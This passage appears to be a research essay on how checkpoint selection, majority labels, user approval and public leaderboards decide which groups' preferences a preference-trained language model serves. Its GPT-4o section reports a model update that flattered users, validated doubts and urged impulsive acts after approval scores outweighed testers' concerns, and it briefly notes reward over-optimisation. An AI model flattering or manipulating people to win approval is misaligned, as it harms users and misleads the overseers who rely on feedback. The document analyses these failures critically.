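In most failures, the model could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. It rarely refused outright. Further fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. The decline began later when the models wrote answers in their own words instead of choosing between two options.

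In the main runs, the training signal favoured one side on every question, so the decline may be faster than in a real dataset with mixed votes. The paper states that the set-up isn't meant to represent deployed models.

The two studies also disagree about how β affects a DPO model's movement from its starting point. Lowering β should let the model move further. Dierking and colleagues found that, after the same number of steps, a lower β did more damage to the model's ability to follow the opposite view, but Bhatia and colleagues report that lowering β made stances move less. DPO can start more slowly when β is small, which would explain the second result if those runs stopped well before convergence. A developer can't tell from β alone how far a particular checkpoint has moved.

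### Averages over education groups

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model fits groups with different levels of education, which none of the experiments above did. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For each held-out comparison, they computed the trained model's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. This margin leaves out the reference model, so a positive value means that the trained model gives a higher probability to the response the person chose.

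In both datasets, education groups with few comparisons tended to have margins below both the micro-average and the macro-average. These groups supplied too few comparisons to lower the micro-average much.

The evidence is weak for any particular group because each test set had only 425 comparisons. Imai and colleagues show group sizes only as the size of the dots on a chart, and their text gives no uncertainty estimates for these averages. A group with 5% of the comparisons would have about 21, and if the model ranked 70% of them correctly, the standard error would be ten percentage points. Noise should put small groups above the average as often as below it, so the same tendency in two datasets is some evidence of a real pattern, but with only a few education groups it could still be chance. The margins also describe the model after training, so a group's low margin may have existed before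 DPO began, in which case no choice of DPO checkpoint caused it.

Imai and colleagues propose changing the training instead of the selection. Their method, MixDPO, replaces DPO's single β with a distribution of values, on the grounds that some preferences are stronger than others:

MixDPO loss = −log [average over β of σ(β × h)]

where h is the reward margin divided by β, as in IPO. The method needs no group labels. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, it raised average margins across the demographic groups they examined. The share of responses that an AI judge preferred to the fine-tuned model's rose from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the distribution. A fuller set of results in the appendix gives 58.7%, 61.0% and 64.0% for the same three methods, which roughly halves the larger gain and cuts the smaller one by almost three quarters. On Anthropic's comparisons, one version of MixDPO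 did 11 points worse than DPO. Average margins can also grow without the model ranking any more comparisons correctly, so the group results don't establish that more people got the response they preferred.

### What majority labels remove

All these measurements depend on what the dataset recorded. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the step before training, when a publisher reduces several people's judgements to one winner. They showed 20 Malaysian participants prompts based on local online discussions, each with three AI-written responses. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, producing 321 sets of judgements, and could accept as many responses as they liked.

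On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses had the support of two or more of the three judges. A dataset that recorded only the winner would drop the others. The chart of winners also gave a misleading picture of which responses people supported:

| Response | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where most judges accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

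Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded responses reflect legitimate cultural and historical viewpoints. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of coherent viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every participant had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The evidence for coherent viewpoints therefore has to come from participants' written reasons.

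The same calculation may explain why A appeared to win so often. Ties are common with three judges, and the paper's definition leaves the tie-break arbitrary. If judges accepted responses at random and ties always went to the earlier letter, A, B and C would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts, close to the actual figures. An overlooked tie-break can therefore make one response look dominant before training starts. Validation labels made in the same way would introduce the same bias into every checkpoint's score.

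People can accept two responses without liking them equally, so an ordinary comparison between them could still record something useful. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and they acknowledge that 20 people can't represent Malaysia.

Some researchers want to reduce the influence of minority labels further. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, treats these labels as harmful to training. Its method identifies them from individual raters' confidence and the stability of judgements across raters, then limits their effect. This is sensible when a minority label is a mistake, but if the label records a different taste, the method reduces the influence of people who hold that taste.

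Keeping individual labels doesn't guarantee a better overall fit either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using either the share of annotators who chose each label or the annotators' individual labels. Training this way changed which comments the models got right, as judged by the annotators, more than it changed their overall agreement with annotators. Two models with similar overall scores can therefore differ in which contested cases they handle well, and a developer who has kept only majority labels can't see the difference.

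### Comparing checkpoint rules directly

The closest thing to a test of selection rules concerns individual annotators. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate how a particular person labels sentence pairs and explains the labels. They used two datasets, each with four annotators. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in VariErr, and how close two questions are in meaning in R2. For each annotator, they fine-tuned a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared model. They then applied DPO, with that person's answer as the preferred response and another annotator's answer to the same item as the rejected one. They call this method CAPO (cross-annotator preference optimization).

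The study compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The main rule used a classifier trained on groups of explanations to tell the four annotators apart, and kept the checkpoint whose outputs the classifier most confidently attributed to the right person. The alternatives were the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the validation set and the last checkpoint. To score the results, an AI judge saw each output beside the four annotators' real answers and picked the answer it most resembled. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

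| Dataset | Model | Chosen by classifier | Lowest development loss | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | Qwen3 4B | 32.8% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| VariErr | Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7% | 27.3% | 29.2% |
| R2 | Qwen3 4B | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| R2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

The classifier rule came first in every row, but the differences are probably noise. In three of the four rows, the classifier's choice and the last checkpoint have identical values on every other measure reported, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint, yet the judge's scores for them differ by up to three points. With 100 test items and four annotators, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On test data, the checkpoint with the lowest development loss got higher classifier confidence than the classifier rule's choice in three of the four settings, even though the rule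 was built to maximise that kind of score. Chen, Hong and colleagues present the comparison only as a check that their rule isn't distorting the results.

The study's design also removes the conflict that makes selection hard, because each annotator had a separate adapter and choosing a checkpoint that suited one person did not affect the other three. The study does show what can be lost when annotators share a model. When one Qwen3 adapter served all four VariErr annotators and received the name of the person to imitate, it predicted their labels about as well as separate adapters did (63.2% against 63.7%). A developer ranking the two systems by label accuracy would have rated them about equal, but the classifier's average confidence in the right annotator was 0.85 with separate adapters and only 0.31 with the shared one.

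Development loss can also favor the wrong checkpoint in DPO. In the training curves of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher evaluation loss went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss kept a worse checkpoint. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used an AI judge to monitor response quality during training, so the 2026 paper goes too far when it rules out early stopping on the grounds that developers can't do this. But the win rate is an average over one judge's tastes, so selecting checkpoints by win rate instead of loss may improve overall quality without showing the developer who benefits.

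### Stopping before responses become uniform

A selection rule can also be based partly on variety. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, noticed that the checkpoint with the highest reward often repeated a few high-scoring sentences. When they trained small language models with PPO, the average reward and the spread of rewards rose together at first. Later the spread fell sharply, while the average could keep rising. They kept a checkpoint with a high average reward from before that fall.

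For DPO, they used new responses from the model at each round and kept the checkpoint with the largest margin between preferred and rejected responses. After that point, the two responses in a pair became nearly identical, so both the margin and the accuracy collapsed. The margin can reveal this problem only because the model keeps supplying new pairs. On a fixed dataset, the margin could keep rising while the model's own responses became uniform.

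This kind of rule might help a minority, because a model that always gives the same answer can never give the minority's. But the spread of rewards is a poor measure of the range of views, because ten sentences with different rewards may all express one opinion, and two opposed answers with the same reward have no spread. Cha and Cho didn't measure results for separate groups or compare their rule with another. The language models they trained on preferences had at most 360 million parameters, every response began from the single word "The", and another model supplied the rewards.

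Cha and Cho's main result was that preference training had trouble restoring rare behaviour missing from the reference model. Before preference training, developers often distil a large model, meaning they train a smaller one to copy it, and this tends to drop rare behaviour. Aligning the larger model first and distilling afterwards usually worked better. If a minority's preferred answers are among the rare behaviour, distilling first could exclude them from every later checkpoint.

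Their explanation seems partly mistaken in saying that DPO gives almost no push towards a response that the reference model makes very rare. DPO starts with a margin of zero for every pair, so no pair begins with a weaker push. The theorem by Chen, Malladi and colleagues on how far the loss must fall gives a better explanation.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary only the selection rule and measure what happens to groups of people who disagree. The experiment would be fairly cheap with models of one to three billion parameters. It could run as follows:

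1. Take a dataset that records who made each comparison, such as Community Alignment, and fix the groups before training. Use prompts that people in every group have judged.
2. Divide the raters, as well as the prompts, into training, validation and test sets, so that the model can't score well by learning individual people's habits.
3. Run DPO with 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds each, always to full length. Saving 20 checkpoints per run gives 720 candidates. Keep the reference model as one more.
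4. Apply each rule to the same candidates, using only validation data: lowest loss, micro-average, macro-average, worst-group score and last checkpoint. Work out afterwards where early stopping would have ended each run, as Apicella and colleagues did.
5. Compare the chosen models' fit to each group on the test set.

The researchers should measure group fit by the model's own ranking of the two responses and report the sign of the reward margin separately. They should also sample the chosen models' responses to contested questions, since Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a minority's answer can become rarer while group fit stays the same. Some of these questions should instruct the model to take a particular view, to test for the loss that Dierking and colleagues found.

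The test set needs more minority raters than most studies have. Suppose two rules choose checkpoints that rank a fifth of the minority's comparisons differently. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in fit at the usual 5% significance level, the number of minority comparisons required is about

7.84 × 0.2 / 0.03² = 1,742

If each person supplies 20 comparisons and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of comparisons needed nearly doubles to 3,400, which would require 170 people. Community Alignment has 3,196 raters across all its languages, so a group making up 10% of them would have about 320 people, and the test set alone would use more than half. Detecting a five-point difference would take only about 61 people.

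Searching through 721 candidates will produce some apparent gains by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of methods that search for better prompts, found that gains for the worst-served group depend on which group is worst and on how many groups the researcher defines. It compared those gains with a chance baseline, and none of the gains that survived its checks carried over to another language model. Researchers could build a similar baseline for the selection experiment by assigning raters to groups at random and reapplying the rules. A gain that also appears for random groups comes from the search, not from the real group's preferences. Repeating the experiment on a second model would show whether a rule's advantage is general.

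Further runs with GR-DPO, the group-robust version of DPO, would show how the effect of selection compares with that of changing the training. The selection rule matters a great deal if the groups' fits diverge across the ordinary DPO candidates while the micro-averages stay close. If the fits rise and fall together, no selection rule can do much for the minority, and the developer has to change the data or the training.

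Researchers could get part of the answer without training new models. Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout their runs, and PRISM records its raters' age, gender, education and employment. Researchers could score those checkpoints on each group's comparisons in PRISM to see whether the models fit different groups best at different training steps.

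## Whose signals decide which model is released

After training, a developer must decide whether to replace the current model with a new candidate. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, expert testers report how a candidate feels to use, members of the public vote on leaderboards, and managers weigh all of this against the company's standards. Most of the people who influence the decision are not raters with a recorded group membership. When their signals conflict, whoever combines them also decides whose preferences count.

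### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented conflict of this kind concerns GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each candidate update went through four kinds of review:

- *Offline evaluations* scored it on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
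- *Expert testers*, who were experienced model designers inside the company, talked to it at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- *Safety evaluations* looked mainly for help with malicious uses and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide. A failure could block the launch.
- *A/B tests* gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

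The April candidate combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) in check. Adding a new signal can weaken the main one even if the existing weights stay the same. For example, a main signal with 50% of the total weight drops to 40% when a new signal with half as much weight is added.

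The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

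### Approval as the deciding score

OpenAI's selection rule required a candidate model to pass the safety evaluations, and after that the average approval of users outweighed everything else. The rule gave no fixed weight to the testers' unease or to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, although the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The score was also a poor check on this candidate because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had helped train the model, which creates a risk of reward over-optimisation. The A/B test also counted side-by-side choices and usage, but flattery could have raised those too.

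OpenAI published no breakdown by user group, so we can't tell whether a majority outvoted a minority in this case. If approval rises by 2 points among 98% of users and falls by 30 points among the other 2%, the average still rises by about 1.4 points, and only a breakdown reveals the loss. A breakdown wouldn't reveal the harm if the people whom flattery harmed also enjoyed it, because their approval would rise too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which fits this second explanation better.

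There would have been enough data to break the results down by group. The statement put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A test on 0.1% of them would include 500,000 people, and a group making up 1% of those would have 5,000 members. With one reaction from each member, the standard error of the group's approval rate would be at most 0.7 percentage points. It is harder to find out who belongs to which group without intruding on users' privacy.

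The case also doesn't prove that expert testers should generally overrule users. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. A tester veto would then block about nine good updates for every four bad ones. That could still be worthwhile, since the previous model stays available while the company investigates. But the testers are a small group of employees, chosen partly because they have absorbed the Model Spec, so giving them a veto adds weight to the developer's values as well as to users' long-term interests.

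OpenAI moved some way towards such a veto. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to announce subtle updates and, in some cases, to let interested users try a model before launch. Those volunteers would give the company earlier warning, but they may differ from other users. In its first statement, OpenAI had gone further on whose preferences count. It acknowledged that a single default can't suit everyone and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on default behaviour.

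### Retiring a model that a minority prefers

A clearer conflict between a majority and a minority later arose over GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

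In the same announcement, dated 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o again. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered a friendlier personality and controls for warmth. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement took effect on 13 February, and that developers could still reach the model through the company's programming interface.

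The 0.1% figure may understate how many people preferred GPT-4o. Of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. If only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, its share among them was also higher. If one user in 20 subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, so the figure leaves out anyone who preferred it but never changed the setting.

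Usage also doesn't measure how much people care. If the retirement hurts 0.1% of users and benefits everyone else, total welfare rises only if the average gain is more than 1/999 of the average loss. OpenAI said the retirement would let it concentrate on the models most people use. That benefit may well exceed that small threshold, but a count of users can't establish whether it does. A developer following the maximin rule would have had a reason to keep GPT-4o, unless the people who liked it could get nearly the same thing from the new controls.

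What these users liked about GPT-4o may have overlapped with what OpenAI was trying to remove. The Decoder describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style. A company might reasonably refuse to supply a trait it considers harmful, even if some people are very attached to it. But OpenAI cited usage and the improvements in newer models as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, not concern about harm.

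OpenAI has since used the same criterion to retire other models. It had used the feedback about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5, citing "limited usage". The notes also describe an update that made another model's answers shorter and less reliant on bullet points. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to announce subtle changes of this kind.

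### Public leaderboards as selectors

Developers can also consult people outside the company. On Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the pooled votes. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that voters will prefer the leading model's answer.

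LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed which models companies release. Companies also enter unreleased models under code names, which LMArena said helps them learn what to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers typically finish with several variants of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, so a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release.

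The leading models' scores are often close. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that only about 50 points separated the top 50 models in May 2026. By Arena's formula, the first would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time (the paper gives 53%), and a model with a 10-point lead would win 51.4% of the time. If a developer releases the higher-scoring of two variants 10 points apart, the mix of voters could easily decide which one that is.

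### Who votes

Arena's voters are not a random sample of the people who use AI models. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, they first choose to use the site and then choose to vote. The way a response is presented may also sway their votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, cautions that such rankings measure preference and not, directly, factual accuracy.

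In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited voters instead of relying on volunteers. All three work for Prolific, the company whose platform supplied the participants. The 23,404 participants came from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages, and then compared them. The authors adjusted the overall results to match census data.

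A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Some of these differences are noise, since many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why age made about twice as much difference as the other characteristics. A developer choosing between those two models could get a different answer from a website with mostly young voters than from a representative sample.

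Language may matter too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models. The pooled ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of these votes. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last when they used only votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They conclude that the pooled ranking hides coherent groups with conflicting preferences.

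Their figures don't establish that voters fall into groups with conflicting preferences. The introduction reports that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models (the abstract puts it at nearly two thirds). But if every voter independently had a 64% chance of preferring the same model in a pair, 72% of votes would cancel without any conflicting groups. The separate rankings for each language fit the votes much better, but some rest on as few as 50 votes, and the authors tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. With 52 scores to adjust, a ranking can fit 50 votes closely by chance.

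The paper's proposed remedy has a similar weakness. It counts a vote as covered if at least one ranking predicts it confidently enough. Five rankings together cover over 96% of votes, against 21% for the pooled ranking. But two rankings, one with widely spaced scores and the other its exact reverse, would cover every vote, so high coverage doesn't prove that voters fall into five groups. The released data also don't identify voters, so researchers can't separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

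Voters' standards can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't explain all of the increase. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

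Approval scores such as thumbs-up rates can mislead when they are compared across time. If users have become harder to please, a candidate tested this month may score lower than the current model did a year ago, even if people would prefer the candidate side by side. An A/B test avoids this problem by testing both models at the same time, but its result still depends on which users respond.

### Testing many variants in private

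A developer with several variants can enter all of them on Arena under code names and release the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta entered in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten that Google entered between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

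Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model to show how luck can inflate the winning score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The reply was stronger on the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that they had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores that determined this figure. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes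 arrived.

A rough calculation supports a figure nearer to LMArena's. Suppose 27 identical variants each get 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 exceeds the true score by about 22 points on average. With 3,000 votes each, the excess is about 13 points. Even these smaller gains would matter when 50 points separate the top 50 models. If Arena then pooled the 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 22 points would fall to about 7 points.

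LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it defended the practice by saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is a good thing.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of people. If the variants really differ, private testing finds the one that Arena's voters like best, and its advantage among them will persist. Other users may not share that preference. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to Arena.

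Voters may influence training as well as selection. Companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains among human voters.

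The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several variants before a release. Arena shares those results privately and requires at least 1,000 votes. If the developer releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The policy sets no fixed limit and doesn't require developers to publish the scores of variants they reject.

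### Reward models chosen by the same voters

Arena's voters can also influence a model before any candidate exists, through the choice of reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which offline test of a reward model best predicts how much people will like the language model trained with it. They had nine reward models score the same responses, used each one's scores to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, and put the nine trained models on Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

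The choice of reward model affected how well the language models scored. The best of the nine scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama model, while four scored slightly below the original. The best predictor of the final scores was a reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Results on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the final scores. With only nine models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the authors had compared many metrics.

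They also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. Even developers who care only about the average therefore have a practical reason to look at the lowest score. But the categories were kinds of task, such as coding and mathematics, not groups of people.

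The study used Arena votes both to score the reward models and to judge the results. It therefore shows that Arena votes predict later Arena votes, but not that they predict what users in general want. Of the earlier votes, 55% were on English prompts and 11% each on Chinese and Russian prompts. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on this set weights those languages in the same proportions, and that choice affects every later checkpoint.

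### What system cards disclose

Outsiders can look for how a company chose its model in its system card, the report on a model's tests that developers often publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that Anthropic takes "snapshots" during training and reports results from the final ones unless otherwise stated. "Final" could mean the last snapshot that training produced or the one that Anthropic picked. Outside testers examine different versions, and their findings contribute to the launch decision. The card covers political even-handedness, social bias and performance in several languages, but has no section on choosing among snapshots or on how well the model suits different groups of users.

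OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. In April 2025, only safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI introduced the new evaluations because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act on its own, which is a different danger from sycophancy.

The shorter OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. The overview doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed the gain against the loss, whether another candidate balanced the two differently, or which users preferred which model. Developers can disclose more, as the Allen Institute did in its report on *Olmo 3*, which explains how the team picked its release candidate.

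## How to make the choice explicit

Every developer who keeps one model out of many applies some selection rule, but outsiders can rarely see what the rule was or what it cost each group. An eight-step procedure would put both on record:

1. Name the groups or data sources whose fit will count, and give the reason for choosing them.
2. Write down the selection score and its weights before training starts.
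3. Keep every person's individual judgements, and reserve some annotators entirely for validation and testing.
4. Record each group's fit at every checkpoint.
5. At least once, train past the point where the stopping rule would have ended the run.
6. Publish which checkpoint each common rule would pick and what each group would lose.
7. Decide, also before training, how close two scores must be to count as tied and how to break ties.
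8. Test the chosen model on fresh data, separately for each group.

Much of this has been proposed or done before. Black and colleagues want developers to justify their criteria in writing, and *D-Hacking* proposes registering fairness tests in advance. Apicella and colleagues trained every network to the end, so they could see what early stopping would have missed. Forde and colleagues argued that disclosing selection decisions and the reasons for them makes accountability possible. Testing on untouched data is standard practice.

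Other parts are untested proposals: holding out all of some annotators' data when choosing among checkpoints, routinely doing the longer run as a check, and listing the rules side by side, with each group's losses. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a preference-trained model.

### Validating on each data source separately

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, first released in December 2025, already chooses checkpoints source by source. It aimed to work out how much each source of preference data contributes to a model. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from and set aside 10% of all examples for a final test. Within each source, they used 75% of the remaining examples for training and 25% for validation. They trained on one source at a time, for at most three passes, and kept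 the checkpoint that did best on that source's validation data. This checkpoint became both the starting point and the reference model for the next source.

A large source therefore can't determine when training on a small one stops. But each choice of checkpoint ignores the effect on earlier sources, so a checkpoint that works well for the ninth source may have undone gains on the first. The researchers trained on the same sources in three different orders, and the resulting models differed from each other by at most twice as much as models from repeated runs with different random seeds. That difference is averaged over examples from all the sources, so the effect on one source could be larger.

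Training source by source also changes how much each source counts. The paper proves that, with perfect optimisation, each source shifts the log-odds between two responses by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. The amount depends on how a source's votes split, not on how many there are. Suppose a source with 9,000 comparisons favours response A by 70% to 30%, and a source with 1,000 favours response B by the same margin. With β = 1, the large source raises the log-odds of A by 0.85 and the small one lowers them by 0.85, so the reference model's preference doesn't change. Training on the pooled data would raise them by 0.66.

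Sequential training thus resembles the macro-average and has the same weakness, since dividing the large source in two would double its influence. In the study, four of the nine sources came from a single collection, FLAN.

These sources are kinds of prompt, and AI ratings determined the preferences, but a developer could split data by annotator group in the same way. The final test's limit of 256 examples per source is also worth copying, because it kept the largest sources from dominating.

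### Individual judgements and held-out annotators

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and which method to use is a central question in the field. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording relevant features of each person who gives feedback, so that developers can later combine the preferences in a "transparent and deliberate manner".

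A dataset of majority verdicts rules this out, and training on it also applies a voting rule that perhaps nobody chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training on majority verdicts amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Training on everyone's individual comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which put B first in the earlier example with three responses. But A wins both of its head-to-head contests there by 60% to 40%, so the Copeland rule puts A first, and a publisher who released only the verdicts would change the winner from B to A.

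Halpern and colleagues also note that a preference model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. Most data splits test only the first two. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four annotators apart. The classifiers were right 57.3% of the time for a single annotation and 96.4% of the time for the average of 50. People evidently have stable habits that a model can learn, so a model might score well on a minority only because it fits the few minority members who helped to train it. Testing the model on people whose annotations were all kept out of training removes that possibility.

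### Regret in the four-checkpoint example

A group's regret is its best fit under any candidate model minus its fit under the chosen one. In the four-checkpoint example, the best majority fit is 76% (checkpoint B) and the best minority fit is 69% (checkpoint D).

| Checkpoint | Majority regret | Minority regret | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
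| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, keeps the candidate whose larger regret across the two groups is smallest. Here that is C. Regret suits a public statement because it gives each group's loss in points and doesn't count the difficulty of predicting a group's choices as a loss.

As a decision rule, minimax regret depends too much on the list of candidates. Suppose the developer also saved a checkpoint E, with a fit of 50% for the majority and 75% for the minority. Nobody would release E, but it raises the best minority fit to 75%. C's larger regret becomes 9 and D's becomes 6, so the rule now picks D. The developer can prevent this by deciding in advance which candidates count, for example only those within five points of the best micro-average. That excludes E, which scores 52.5, and leaves C as the choice.

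Regret also works well as a tie-break. Suppose the groups use the model in the same 90/10 proportion as they supply comparisons. Before training, the developer writes down that the highest micro-average wins, that scores within one point of it count as tied, and that the smallest maximum regret breaks ties. B and C are 0.1 points apart, so they tie, and C wins because its maximum regret is smaller.

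One point is roughly the standard error of B's lead over C with 2,000 validation comparisons. A developer could instead base the band on how much the score varies between repeated runs, as *Shapley-based* did with three seeds to judge whether other differences were large. But three seeds give a very rough estimate. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. With ten seeds, it would run from about 0.5 to 1.3. The band's width hardly matters in this example, because any band of at least 0.1 points leads to C.

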